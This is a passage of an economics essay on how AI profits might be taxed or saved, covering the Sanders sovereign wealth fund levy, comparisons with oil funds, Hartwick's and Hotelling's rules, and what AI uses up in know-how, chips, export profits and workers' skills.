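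However, not everyone had equal access to the text. Lawfare notes that Google and Meta had data from their own products, and that OpenAI gathered data in ways that would no longer work or that a court would now be more likely to find illegal. Newcomers are short of data. A company that collected its data when this was easier may earn a rent from it, and the public has a much better claim to that part of its profits. But the rent is probably small, since some companies have found enough data to build open models that trail the leaders by only a few months.

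Some proposals would charge for the knowledge directly. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey wants to tax a model's parameters (the numbers that a developer adjusts in training) the way Alaska taxes barrels of oil. He suggests a rate of millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. Those rates would raise far less. At a millionth of a penny, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000, and raising $10 million from it would take a rate a thousand times higher. The number of parameters also does not measure knowledge as barrels measure oil, because a developer could train a smaller model on more text and pay less tax.

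*The AI Dividend*, published on Schneier on Security in 2023, proposed that companies pay a tiny fee for each word or pixel their models produce. Words and pixels would be easier to count than rent, but a company would owe the fee even if it earned no rent, and would pass some of it on to users.

The researcher Nick Vincent (2026) proposes taxing the rent itself. He would presume that a fixed share of the rent from a highly capable model comes from shared data, and let companies reduce their tax by proving otherwise. In his example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rent and the presumed share is half, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company shows that half of the data behind the model's abilities was licensed or otherwise fairly acquired, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. This would give companies a reason to pay authors. But Vincent says the 50 percent is a placeholder, and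 the true share could be close to zero if the data was available to every rival.

### A surprise levy and an expected one

A government that takes half of a company's shares without warning cannot change what the company has already done. If everyone also believed the government would never do it again, the levy would deter nothing, however unfair it might be.

Investors who expect a levy will fund fewer projects. Suppose they need a return of 12 percent a year. If they know that the state will take half of whatever they build and pay none of the cost, a project has to earn 24 percent before they will fund it. Even an uncertain levy can deter them. A 40 percent chance of losing half lowers the expected return by a fifth, so a project that would earn 15 percent without a levy has an expected return of 12 percent, and any higher chance makes it not worth funding. Projects with very large rents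 would still go ahead, but those with thin margins would not.

A single levy can raise such expectations well beyond AI. UnHerd sees no clear line between nationalising AI and nationalising any other industry, and an investor in fusion power or gene therapy might not see one either. In any case, a levy would no longer be a surprise, because investors have been able to read the Sanders bill since June 2026. If they keep buying AI shares, they presumably think it will not pass.

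The incentive claim may be stronger for AI than for oil. Oil that nobody drills is still there in twenty years, but when a discovery comes late, its users lose the benefit in the meantime, and by Nordhaus's estimate users receive nearly all the value of new technology. Hoover makes a related point about the gains to firms that build on AI. But people who think AI is advancing too fast would count some delay as a benefit, and Sanders himself warns of systems that could function independently of humans, with catastrophic results.

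AI companies can also move, unlike oil fields. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) finds much in common between AI and oil, but notes that oil must be produced where it is found, whereas AI companies present AI as something any country can grow. The Sanders bill tries to prevent such moves. If an American AI company merged into a foreign one and its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, the United States would still treat it as American, unless it did substantial business in its new home country. This could stop a company from moving only its legal home abroad, but it would not apply to a new company set up in London or Singapore.

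### Why the Sanders levy would recur

Sanders describes his tax as one-time, but a covered company would also have to match every later share issue with free shares for the fund. Under the text in the U.S. Senate record, this includes shares promised to staff years earlier. The company gets no credit for shares it buys back.

Suppose the first levy has already happened, and the fund and the private owners each hold half of a company worth $200 billion. The company now sells new shares to raise $20 billion for a data centre that is worth exactly what it costs. It also has to give the fund the same number of new shares for free.

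| Value of holdings, $ billion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners | 100 | 90 |
| The fund | 100 | 110 |
| New investors | 0 | 20 |
| Whole company | 200 | 220 |

The new investors will pay only what their shares are worth, so the earlier private owners bear the whole cost of the free shares, $10 billion, or half of the money raised. For them to break even, the $20 billion data centre would have to be worth $40 billion. The rule that the sponsors call a one-time tax therefore doubles the return needed from every new project that the company funds with new shares.

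If the company paid for the data centre out of its own profits, the private owners would bear half the cost and get half the value, so the clause would not discourage them. Borrowing works in much the same way. The clause would therefore have little effect on a company like NVIDIA, which can pay for its research from profits, but a large effect on a young developer that needs outside money. It would also encourage developers to take on debt, which is risky in a business with uncertain income.

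Staff pay has a similar problem. If the company pays an engineer $1 million in cash, the private owners bear half of it, because the fund owns half of the company. If it pays $1 million in shares, it has to give the fund the same number of shares for free, and the private owners bear almost the full million. Start-ups rely on shares because they have little cash.

The industry also faces the levy repeatedly, because any company owes it when its yearly AI receipts pass $200 million. A firm with receipts of $190 million would lose half its stock if it grew another 6 percent.

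The clause prevents private owners from issuing themselves cheap shares until the fund's half shrinks to almost nothing. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, observes that the government's stake would stay at 50 percent permanently while other shareholders' stakes shrank. The fund could instead protect its stake by buying half of each new issue at the price other investors pay, much as Norway pays its share of the costs of an oil field. But it would mostly lack the cash to do this because it could not sell shares.

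The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would give China the lead in AI. Nobody has tested this forecast, which covers an entire industry. The effect on share issues, however, follows from the text of the bill.

### Funds with no oil behind them

Several countries have built large public funds without relying on a natural resource. In 1997, Canada created a board to invest its public pension money, and the board now manages more than C$700 billion from workers' and employers' contributions, according to Hoover. Hoover praises the board's safeguards against political interference and concludes that a fund's success depends more on how it is run than on where its money comes from.

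Singapore has no oil either. Its government set up Temasek in 1974 to hold the state's shares in local companies, and GIC in 1981 to invest the country's reserves, which came largely from years of budget surpluses. Temasek valued its portfolio at S$434 billion in March 2025. It has long owned large stakes in companies, as Sanders's fund would, but the state paid for its original stakes.

New Zealand's government pays into a fund from general taxes to help meet the future cost of pensions. The fund began investing in 2003 and held about NZ$85 billion in mid-2025. The government suspended contributions from 2009 to 2017, after the financial crisis strained its budget. A state that borrows to fill a fund gains only if the fund earns more than the interest on the debt. This would also apply to the United States, which runs large deficits. If Congress put AI taxes into a fund and borrowed the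 same amount to pay for something else, it would have saved nothing.

Ireland is the closest parallel to AI. American technology and drug companies book large profits there, many of them from patents and software. Irish corporation tax receipts rose from less than €5 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding a large payment of back taxes by Apple. Ten corporate groups pay more than half of this tax, so a few decisions by American companies could eliminate much of it. In 2024 Ireland passed a law to put 0.8 percent of its national output, a little over €4 billion, into the Future Ireland Fund every year until 2035. It also set up a smaller fund for infrastructure and climate projects, and that autumn the government expected the two funds to hold about €16 billion by the end of 2025.

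People, mostly in other countries, made the software and medicines behind this money, and Ireland did not claim to own them. It taxed the profits at a low rate that companies knew in advance, and saved part of the receipts because they might not last. The same reasoning would apply equally well to AI profits.

The objection therefore does not rule out an AI fund, but it does count against some ways of filling one. It is a good answer to the claim that Americans already own half of the AI companies because they helped to write the internet. It also holds, on incentives, against the Sanders levy, which takes half of each company without sharing its costs and does so again whenever the company issues shares. It has little force against a tax on rent that is announced in advance and refunds losses at the same rate as it taxes profits, or against saving part of ordinary company tax, as Ireland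 does. Either would raise far less than the $7 trillion Sanders expects.

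## Hartwick's rule and why it works

Ireland saves part of its company tax in case that revenue stops, whereas an oil country knows its revenue will stop. Hartwick's rule gives the amount an oil country must save for people to live as well after the oil runs out as they did before.

The rule grew out of a 1970s worry that economies would decline as they used up their oil and minerals. Hamilton and Hartwick (2014), in *Wealth and sustainability*, recall that economists in 1974 did not know whether this decline was unavoidable. Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, a working paper that a journal published in 1974, asked whether people could consume the same amount every year forever if production always needed some of a finite resource. Any constant rate of use, however small, would eventually exhaust the resource, so yearly use would have to shrink towards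 zero without ever reaching it, and without output falling.

Solow found that a country can maintain consumption per head while using up a finite resource, provided that machines and buildings can replace enough of the resource. Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, showed that consumption per head stays constant if the country uses up the resource efficiently and always invests an amount equal to the current rent.

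### Hotelling's rule

Hartwick's result relies on an older one about how fast owners should sell their oil. Suppose a barrel earns a rent of $40 today and the interest rate is 5 percent. An owner who sells the barrel and invests the money will have $42 in a year. An owner who expects next year's rent to be $45 will earn more by leaving the barrel in the ground. When many owners do this, less oil reaches the market now and more reaches it later, so today's rent goes up and next year's comes down. If owners expect $41, they pump more now and the opposite happens. Owners stop changing their plans only when the rent rises at the rate of interest, to $42.

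This is Hotelling's rule, which the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931. *Guidelines for Exploiting Natural Resource Wealth* (van der Ploeg, 2013) describes it as the condition under which society does not mind whether an extra unit is extracted or left in the ground. The rule applies to the rent, so the price rises by a smaller percentage. If the barrel costs $30 to produce, its price rises from $70 to $72, or less than 3 percent.

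### The derivation

Let F(K, R) be what an economy produces in a year from a stock of capital K, such as machines and buildings, and a yearly flow R of the resource. (In Korinek and Lockwood's formula, F was a single factor.) The number of workers and the technology stay the same. People consume C and invest the rest, which adds to K. Extraction costs nothing, so the price p of a unit of the resource is all rent, and the year's rent is pR.

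In a competitive economy, firms use capital until one more unit adds only the interest rate, r, to output. They buy the resource until one more unit adds only its price, p. If the country invests exactly the rent, it consumes what remains:

C = F(K, R) − pR

Now let a short time pass, and write Δ for the change in each quantity. Output changes by r·ΔK because there is more capital, and by p·ΔR because the country uses a different amount of the resource. Investment, pR, changes by p·ΔR + R·Δp. So

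ΔC = r·ΔK + p·ΔR − p·ΔR − R·Δp = r·ΔK − R·Δp

Under Hartwick's rule the new capital equals the rent, so ΔK = pR. Under Hotelling's rule the rent per unit grows at the rate of interest, so Δp = r·p. Putting both in gives

ΔC = r·p·R − R·r·p = 0

Using less of the resource lowers output and required investment by the same amount, so consumption is unaffected. Each unit extracted also becomes more valuable, so the country has to invest more per unit, and the return on the capital it has just added covers exactly that increase.

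### A country that lives on 15 years of reserves for ever

Suppose that output follows a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which each input earns a fixed share of output:

F = A·K^0.3·R^0.1

Capital earns 30 percent of output, the resource 10 percent and workers the remaining 60 percent. A stands for labour and technology, both constant. If output is 100, the resource rent is 10, so the country invests 10 and consumes 90. Suppose it starts with capital of 300, uses 100 units of the resource a year and has 1,500 units in the ground, enough for 15 years at the current rate.

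Capital grows by 10 each year. Doubling the capital lets the country produce the same output with an eighth (one half cubed) of the resource, because capital's share is three times the resource's share.

| Year | Capital | Resource used per year | Resource left | Rent per unit | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 1,500 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 30 | 600 | 12.5 | 375 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 90 | 1,200 | 1.6 | 94 | 6.40 | 2.5% |

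In every row the country produces 100, earns a rent of 10 and consumes 90. At the start it has enough of the resource for 15 years at that year's rate of use. By the same measure, it has enough for 30 years in year 30 and for 60 years in year 90, and the deposit never runs out.

The reserves determine how much the country can consume, but halving them would lower the amount it could consume forever by only 8 percent, to about 83, because the resource contributes so little to production in this economy.

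If the shares are swapped, so that capital earns 10 percent of output and the resource earns 30, the country invests 30 and consumes 70. Capital doubles within ten years, but doubling it cuts resource use by only a fifth, and the 1,500 units run out after about 18 years. Production then stops, even though the country has invested all of its rent. No deposit would be large enough, because sustaining production forever would take an infinite amount of the resource. The same happens with equal shares, but more slowly. This is why Solow required capital's share to be larger than the resource's, as Hamilton (2015) notes in *Measuring sustainability in the UN system of environmental economic accounting*.

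### What has to hold

By year 90 the country in the example makes the same goods with a sixty-fourth of the resource. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the amount of resource needed per unit of output can keep falling without limit, which is hard to believe of physical materials. An aluminium can needs some aluminium however good the factory is. If each unit of output needs a fixed minimum of an exhaustible resource, no amount of saving can keep consumption constant forever.

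The example also assumes that capital never wears out. If 4 percent of it wore out each year, the country would have to spend 12 on replacements in the first year and 48 once its capital reached 1,200. Once capital reached 2,500, replacements would take all of the country's output. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) show that such steady decay undermines the constant-consumption result. I think this problem is more damaging than the limits on substitution, because every machine wears out and, in this model, only technical progress can solve it.

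Hartwick's rule isn't enough when the population is growing. A country with wealth of 500 and population growth of 2 percent a year has to add 10 to its wealth in the first year to keep wealth per head level.

Hartwick's rule also depends on correct prices. The rent must reflect the real scarcity of the resource, and producers must pay for the damage they cause, such as pollution. Oil prices have not followed Hotelling's smooth path, and in 1986 they collapsed. An exporter also faces prices it does not control. Suppose a country has oil worth 500 and sells 10 of it while a rising world price adds 10 to the value of the rest. It could spend the whole 10 and be as rich as before, as long as the price rise lasted.

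### Adding up every kind of capital

Hartwick's model has one resource and one kind of capital. Dixit, Hammond and Hoel (1978), in *On Hartwick's Rule for Constant Utility and Regular Maximin Paths*, extended the rule to any number of stocks. In their version, the total value of net investment has to be zero, with depletion counted as negative investment. A country may run down its oil if it builds up enough of something else, such as roads, forests or knowledge.

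The reasoning behind Hartwick's rule does not depend on a particular production formula. At any moment, competitive firms make the most valuable mix of consumer goods and new capital that they can at current prices. A small step from today's mix to tomorrow's, or the reverse, cannot raise the total value, so the total does not change. A rise in consumption therefore requires an equal fall in the value of net investment, and consumption cannot change if that value stays the same, measured in today's money.

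A country could therefore keep consumption constant while adding the same positive amount to its wealth for ever, but this would be wasteful, because nobody would ever enjoy the extra capital. It could not run a constant deficit for ever, because its wealth would run out.

Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002), in *The Hartwick Rule*, use this general version to show that the rule can work even where machines cannot replace nature, contrary to a common belief. They describe an economy that needs a fixed amount of raw material for each unit of output but takes it from a source that regrows, such as a forest. If the economy holds both the forest and its sawmills constant, net investment is zero and consumption stays constant without any substitution.

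### Why investing the rent today proves little

Hartwick hoped his rule would solve what he called "the ethical problem of the current generation short-changing future generations". Asheim and colleagues argue that it can't, because a generation can follow the rule exactly and still consume too much.

Suppose that geologists in the country with 15 years of reserves overestimate them. The country decides to produce 110, invest the full rent of 11 and consume 99. Producing a tenth more takes 2.6 times as much of the resource, because using more of it adds so little to output. The country invests all its rent and the price rises at the rate of interest, yet the deposit runs out in just under nine years.

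A generation can invest all its resource rent and still consume more than could be kept up for ever, even if everyone foresees the future correctly. Asheim and colleagues construct a case in which one generation does this. The next consumes far more, wears out the machines and empties the deposit, and afterwards nobody has anything. Since later people will produce nothing, well-informed owners have no reason to hold oil back in the hope of selling it to them at a high price. Oil is therefore cheap today, and the first generation needs to invest only a little to offset the loss of it.

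Asheim and colleagues also find the opposite case, in which a generation runs down its total wealth while consuming less than it could sustain. Net investment can mislead in these ways only if consumption switches between rising and falling at some point. They report a result by the economist John Pezzey that negative net investment reliably shows consumption is too high to sustain if society discounts future welfare at a constant rate and uses its resources efficiently. Even then, positive net investment doesn't guarantee that consumption is sustainable.

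They conclude that the rule has "little prescriptive value", because a government would need to know all future prices and technology to rely on it. That seems right for a government that wants proof that its path is sustainable. But it is too harsh for a country that is spending its oil money and building nothing, because a negative figure is the warning that country needs.

### What oil states would own

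Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva (2005), in *Capital Accumulation and Resource Depletion*, estimated how much capital 70 countries would have had in 2000 if they had followed the rule since 1970. They started with each country's capital in 1970 and added each year's rent from oil, gas, coal and nine other minerals. They then compared the result with an estimate of the buildings, machines and infrastructure the country actually had.

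| Country | Resource rent, average share of GDP | Change in capital in 2000 if the country had followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 32.6% | +359% |
| Venezuela | 27.7% | +272% |
| Gabon | 24.1% | +80% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 23.6% | +182% |
| Algeria | 23.3% | +51% |
| Indonesia | 12.5% | −27% |
| Malaysia | 8.3% | −53% |
| Norway | 4.3% | −14% |

A minus sign means the country invested more than the rule required. Nigeria had about $54 billion of capital, in 1995 dollars, and would have had about $245 billion if it had followed the rule. No country in the study whose rents averaged more than 15 percent of GDP had followed the rule. Average income fell between 1970 and 2000 in both Nigeria and Venezuela.

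In their working paper, Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva concluded that Venezuela, Trinidad and Tobago, and Gabon would be as wealthy as South Korea if they had followed Hartwick's rule. In the journal version (2006), they wrote instead that the three would have as much produced capital as South Korea. This is a smaller claim, because produced capital includes machines but not the skills of a country's workers.

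The figures probably overstate the loss. The World Bank data behind them did not include the cost of extracting the last and most expensive barrel, so its estimates of the rents are too high. The method also treats every dollar invested as a dollar of useful capital. Under a stricter version of the rule, Nigeria would have had to invest 36 percent of its GDP in 1987. It is hard to imagine any government spending that much well, and some of the money would have gone into projects that nobody needed.

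Investing abroad avoids part of this problem. Botswana, which is not in the table of results, invested its diamond money and held some of it overseas when its officials doubted the country could use more at home. The study counts only capital inside each country, so it would miss such savings. This doesn't excuse the oil states it highlights, however, since all of them had large foreign debts in 2000.

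### The accounts that governments could use

Adjusted net saving, also called genuine saving, turns the general form of the rule into a yearly statistic. Our World in Data's *Adjusted net saving (current US dollars)* (2026) gives the World Bank's definition, which is national saving plus spending on education, minus the wear of capital, the depletion of energy, minerals and forests, and the damage from carbon dioxide. The series runs from 1990 to 2021.

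Suppose a country with a GDP of 100 has net saving of 12 in its ordinary accounts and spends 4 on education. It extracts oil worth 18 in rent and causes climate damage of 1. Its adjusted net saving is 12 + 4 − 18 − 1, or −3. The ordinary accounts show positive saving, but the country's wealth is slowly shrinking.

The World Bank also estimates the stocks themselves, most recently in *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024*, which covers 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. After inflation, wealth per head grew by about 21 percent over those years, compared with about 50 percent for GDP per head. Produced capital per head rose by 47 percent and human capital, meaning the earning power of the workforce, by 9 percent. Wealth in oil, gas, coal and minerals fell by only 2.5 percent per head, partly because companies kept finding more. Wealth in renewable resources such as farmland, forests and fish fell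 by more than 20 percent.

The world as a whole has met the rule's test, but wealth per head fell or barely changed in 27 countries, most of them poor. In 15 percent of countries, GDP per head grew while wealth per head declined. The World Bank regards stable wealth per head as only a minimum condition for sustainable development.

The total also assumes, as the Cobb-Douglas example did, that one kind of capital can replace another. The accounts add up factories and fisheries in dollars, so a new factory can make up for a lost fishery. The World Bank now accepts that this is doubtful for things like fertile land and clean water, which have no replacement. In its trial estimates with limited substitution, renewable natural resources make up a much larger share of total wealth, so their decline would count for more.

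### Who owns the capital, and how much is enough

The derivation does not depend on who invests the rent. A private oil company that put all of it into factories would satisfy the rule as well as a state fund would. Total consumption would stay constant even if one family owned all the new capital. Asheim and colleagues leave the division of income within each generation out of their model. A public fund does not guarantee that the country follows the rule. If citizens save less because they expect the fund to look after them, the fund can grow while the nation's total wealth does not.

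The rule also assumes that constant consumption is the right goal. Economists became interested in that goal partly because the philosopher John Rawls had asked how to share the burden of saving fairly between earlier and later generations. In a poor country, constant consumption means staying poor. Hamilton and colleagues call a permanent commitment to zero net saving "extreme" as a development policy, and suggest that countries save a fixed amount on top of the rent. If that amount is G, the same algebra gives ΔC = r·G, so consumption rises every year by the return on the extra saving. At an interest rate r of 10 percent, saving an extra 1 this year raises next year's consumption by 0.1, but consumption starts lower. Algebra can't determine whether people alive now owe their successors that rise, or owe them less because technical progress will make them richer anyway, since that is a question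 about fairness.

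## What AI uses up, and what Hartwick's rule then asks

Under Hartwick's rule, a country replaces what it uses up, so applying it to AI means finding out what AI uses up. That could be the know-how in the models, the equipment that runs them, the profits developers earn while they are ahead, or the skills of people whose work AI can do.

In the general version of the rule, having less of something counts as a loss. A lower price for the same thing usually does not, because the buyer gains what the seller loses. Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, point out that these gains and losses cancel only in a closed economy, such as the whole world. If the buyer is in another country, a price change makes one country richer and the other poorer.

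### Know-how

Using a model does not use it up, so a country that earned an AI rent of 100 a year forever could spend all of it each year without leaving later generations worse off.

AI models, however, lose their value to developers very quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software builders can easily switch between models. A leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other firms took about four fifths of what it lost. Large companies with contracts do not buy there and probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, the leading models did not lose share in translation.

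Developers stop offering a version of a model after about sixteen months, when few people still pay for it, though it works as well as it did on its first day. For the developer, this is almost as bad as an oil well running dry, but society still has the old model and now has a better one too.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 14 to 24 percent of spending on new versions adds to the total value of the versions on sale, while the rest replaces versions that competition has made obsolete. Those figures are useful to an investor, but they would mislead as a guide to national saving, because a country following them would set money aside to make up for the arrival of better models.

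AI uses up some natural resources, such as the gas that power stations burn to supply data centres. Adjusted net saving already subtracts the depletion of that gas, whoever uses the electricity, so gas burned for AI needs no special rule.

### Chips and data centres

Equipment wears out, and a country that does not replace it will produce less. The amount to set aside for replacement depends on how long the equipment lasts. Suppose companies own chips that cost $600 billion and earn $150 billion a year from them after paying for power and staff. If the chips last six years, replacing them costs $100 billion a year and leaves a surplus of $50 billion. If they last three years, replacement costs $200 billion a year, and the companies lose $50 billion a year.

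Microsoft and Alphabet assume that their servers last six years and Meta assumes 5.5, while Amazon cut its estimate to five years for part of its fleet in 2025. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks these estimates are too long and expects the largest companies to understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) reports that one investment manager thinks the hardware could be worthless in as little as three years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal adds that even if the chips still work, the accounts could be wrong and the investment could be unprofitable.

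The dispute mixes two causes of a chip's falling value, physical wear and the falling price of computing power. If a $40,000 chip burns out after four years, somebody has to replace it. But if $10,000 then buys the same computing power, a society that wants only to maintain its capacity needs to set aside $10,000, not $40,000. Competing companies cannot stop at $10,000, because they have to match what their rivals buy.

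Hartwick's rule requires replacing worn-out chips, but it gives no reason for a public fund. Companies that want to stay in business replace their own chips, and at present they are buying far more than they wear out. The rule is an argument against taxing away the money companies need for replacements, because such a tax would run down the country's capital even if the government called the proceeds savings.

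### Profits that fade

Suppose a developer charges a hospital $100,000 a year for a service that costs $30,000 to provide, including a normal return. A rival then matches the service, and competition pushes the price down to $30,000. The developer loses $70,000 a year and the hospital gains $70,000. If both are in the same country, that country is no poorer. It is probably a little richer, because clinics that could not afford the old price can now buy the service.

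Buyers are already gaining in this way. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of AI capability fell by about 70 percent a year. Developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, so the fall came from the release of cheaper and better models.

The government may still lose revenue if it taxed the developer's profit and the hospital is a charity that pays no tax, even though the nation's income does not fall. That is a good reason not to rely on AI taxes for permanent spending, just as Ireland tries not to rely on its company tax, but it does not mean the country has used anything up.

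Profits earned abroad are different. When they end, the foreign buyers keep the gain and the exporting country has lost an income. Take a country whose developers earn a rent of 100 a year for ten years, 60 of it from foreigners, when the interest rate is 3 percent. The 60 a year is worth about 512 today:

60 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 512

At 3 percent interest, 512 supports spending of about 15.4 a year forever. The country should therefore spend 15.4 of the 60, save the other 44.6, and reinvest the interest.

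| End of year | Value of the foreign profits still to come | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| 1 | 467 | 45 | 512 |
| 5 | 275 | 237 | 512 |
| 10 | 0 | 512 | 512 |

The foreign profits run down as an oil field does, and the savings replace them. The country can spend all of the other 40 a year, because when that part of the profit ends, domestic buyers will pay 40 less and the country can still consume as much as before. If it treated all 100 like oil income, it would save 74.4 a year, two thirds more than the rule requires.

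Foreign shareholders reduce the figure. If they own a quarter of the developers, domestic shareholders receive 75 of the 100, and domestic buyers pay 40 of that 100. The country therefore gains only 35 a year from the rest of the world and should save about 26. The 60 paid by foreign buyers should also exclude whatever the developers must spend on research to keep earning it, since that part is quasi-rent.

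Profits are more likely to shrink gradually than to stop after ten years. For income that declines at a steady rate, with a constant population, van der Ploeg calculates the share to save as the rate of decline divided by the sum of that rate and the interest rate. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a country should save half of an export profit that shrinks by 3 percent a year and 77 percent of one that shrinks by 10 percent. It need not save any of a profit that never shrinks.

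It is hard to say how fast AI profits will shrink. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that gets ahead of its main rivals loses 40 to 50 percent of its lead in capability within a year. If export profits shrank that fast, the country should save about 95 percent of them. But the extra revenue that came with the lead did not measurably decline over the same period.

Countries that buy AI from abroad benefit when AI profits fade, because their import bill falls. Rising oil rents have the opposite effect on oil importers. Arrow and colleagues assumed that the rent on oil rose by 5 percent a year between 1995 and 2000. They calculated that the expected rise made the United States, a large buyer, about $1.4 trillion poorer over the five years and made Venezuela $322 billion richer. Without that gain, Venezuela's total investment would have been negative.

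A country that imports AI may still need to save more if AI profits do not fade. In the main version of Wossnig's simulation, the foreign AI owner uses its licence fees to buy the country's companies, and foreigners end up owning about 70 percent of the capital stock. AI has depleted nothing there, but the country pays for its imports partly by selling assets, which is negative saving under the general rule.

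### When skills lose their value

National wealth accounts usually value human capital, meaning people's skills, as the wages they can expect to earn over the rest of their working lives. By this measure, Arrow and colleagues put American human capital at about $60 trillion in 1995, out of total wealth of $79 trillion, excluding health. Human capital was also the largest part of non-health wealth in China, Brazil and India, though not in Venezuela. If AI cut expected American wages by a tenth, human capital of that size would fall by $6 trillion, more than the $5.7 trillion the country added to its wealth in the following five years.

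Most of that loss might be a transfer. Suppose a translator earns $50,000 a year. A developer then offers translation of the same quality for $25,000, at a running cost of $10,000. The translator takes another job that pays $30,000. The translator loses $20,000 a year, clients save $25,000 and the developer gains $15,000. Together, the three groups are $20,000 better off, because society still gets the translation and now gets the translator's other work.

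| Thousand dollars a year | Translator | Clients | Developer | The translator's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one country | −20 | +25 | +15 | +20 |
| Developer abroad | −20 | +25 | abroad | +5 |
| Clients abroad | −20 | abroad | +15 | −5 |
| Clients and developer abroad | −20 | abroad | abroad | −20 |

The value of the translator's skill falls by the same amount in every row. In the first two rows, the country is richer overall and the general rule requires no extra saving. The translator has a good claim to compensation, but it would be paid now, out of the gains of clients and developers. A fund that saved the money for later generations would not help the translator.

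In the last two rows the country has lost export income, as it does when a developer's foreign profits fade. Countries that sell translation, programming or call-centre work abroad could lose income in the same way without owning any AI. If such a country knew ten years ahead that AI would replace its translators, it should save about three quarters of the extra $20,000 that each of them earns until then. AI gives these countries a stronger reason to save than it gives many of the countries that develop it, but they would have no AI profits to save from.

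Society can lose even when everyone lives in one country. If the translator never finds another job, society gets the same translation as before but spends $10,000 a year on running the model, a loss of $10,000 a year. Its saving would have to cover the value of all those lost years. Society also loses if people stop learning or practising a skill it still needs, for example when doctors rely on AI to read scans and can no longer catch its mistakes. Fewer people then have the skill, so its quantity falls, as with oil. Under Hartwick's rule, the country would have to train new people or build something else of equal value.

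Spending on education can hide the problem. *Training for Obsolescence* (2025) models a technology that makes a skill easier to teach while lowering its wage. A school that looks only at how well students learn would teach more of that skill just as employers need it less. Adjusted net saving values education at what was spent on it. The country in the earlier example spent 4 on education and had adjusted net saving of −3. If half of that spending went on skills that AI was about to make worthless, the true figure would be −5.

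Economists disagree about whether wages will fall. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes that some workers are perfect substitutes for AI. Their pay falls with the price of AI during the transition and then rises again, while workers whose skills complement AI gain throughout. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), average wages fall only if employers can replace workers with AI more easily than existing estimates suggest. Otherwise wages rise but output rises faster, so human wealth grows while labour's share of income shrinks.

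The evidence so far is mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews studies that link AI to more jobs in Europe before chatbots became common and to fewer in parts of the United States. Another study found that chatbots spread quickly but had small effects on pay and hours in their first years. These findings do not rule out a large fall in the value of skills later, but no national account could yet put a figure on one.

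### Technical progress as a form of saving

Hartwick's derivation assumes that technology stands still. If it improves, later people can produce more with the same capital, so the present generation can save less. Weitzman (1997), in *Sustainability and Technical Progress*, worked out how much difference this makes. He asked what constant level of yearly consumption would have the same present value as everything the economy will in fact consume. Without technical progress, the answer is simply national income after subtracting the wear of capital and the depletion of nature. With it, the answer is higher by the proportion

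λ ÷ (r − g)

where λ is the yearly growth in output that extra capital cannot explain, r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of national income.

Suppose national income is 100 and technology improves by 1 percent a year. This year's progress adds 1 to income in every later year. Next year's adds slightly more, because the economy has grown by 2.5 percent, but it is worth less today because it comes a year later and the interest rate is 5 percent. Adding up all the years gives 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.025), or 40, so the constant level is 140. By comparison, Weitzman put the correction for pollution and resource depletion in the United States at about 2 percent of income.

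Weitzman warned that nobody should feel comfortable projecting such rough numbers into an indefinite future. AI makes such projections harder. If it doubled the rate of technical progress to 2 percent and raised growth to 4 percent, the premium would rise from 40 to 200 percent. But faster growth would probably raise interest rates too, and with an interest rate of 7 percent the premium would be only 67 percent. The premium can also be negative, for example in a country whose exports keep falling in price, as an AI exporter's might.

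Arrow and colleagues reach a similar result by treating time as an asset. If technology improves while people wait, each year adds to a country's wealth as an investment would. They approximate this by adding the rate of technical progress to the growth rate of wealth per person. American wealth per person grew by 0.22 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, and adding technical progress of 1.48 percent raises the figure to 1.70. The United States could therefore have let its other wealth per person shrink by more than 1 percent a year and still passed this test. In Venezuela, productivity was falling by about 2 percent a year, so the same adjustment turned a 0.8 percent annual decline in wealth per person into one of about 2.9 percent.

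In the export example, even slow technological progress could cancel the saving that Weitzman's test requires. Suppose the country produces 940 a year apart from its AI exports, earns 60 in foreign profit and consumes all 1,000. If technology raises the 940 by about 0.14 percent a year for ever, the country passes the test without saving anything. But its consumption would rise to about 1,012 in the tenth year, drop to 953 when the profits ended and take another 35 years to get back to 1,000. The country can pass despite this drop because Weitzman's measure is an average over all future years. Hartwick's rule is meant to keep consumption from ever falling, and for that the country would still have to save in the first ten years.

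Much of the progress expected from AI also depends on what developers spend on research. If a government saved less because it expected AI to make the country richer, but also taxed away the money that pays for this research, it would reduce the growth it was counting on.

The growth is not certain either. If the country saves 44.6 a year and technology also improves, later people will have 15.4 a year more than they needed. If it saves nothing and technology stands still, they will have 60 a year less than people had while the profits lasted. A country that cannot tell whether technology will improve has good reason to save its foreign AI profits. It has much less reason to save the profits its developers earn at home, because home buyers get those back through lower prices whether or not the economy grows.

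## Whether later generations will be richer or poorer

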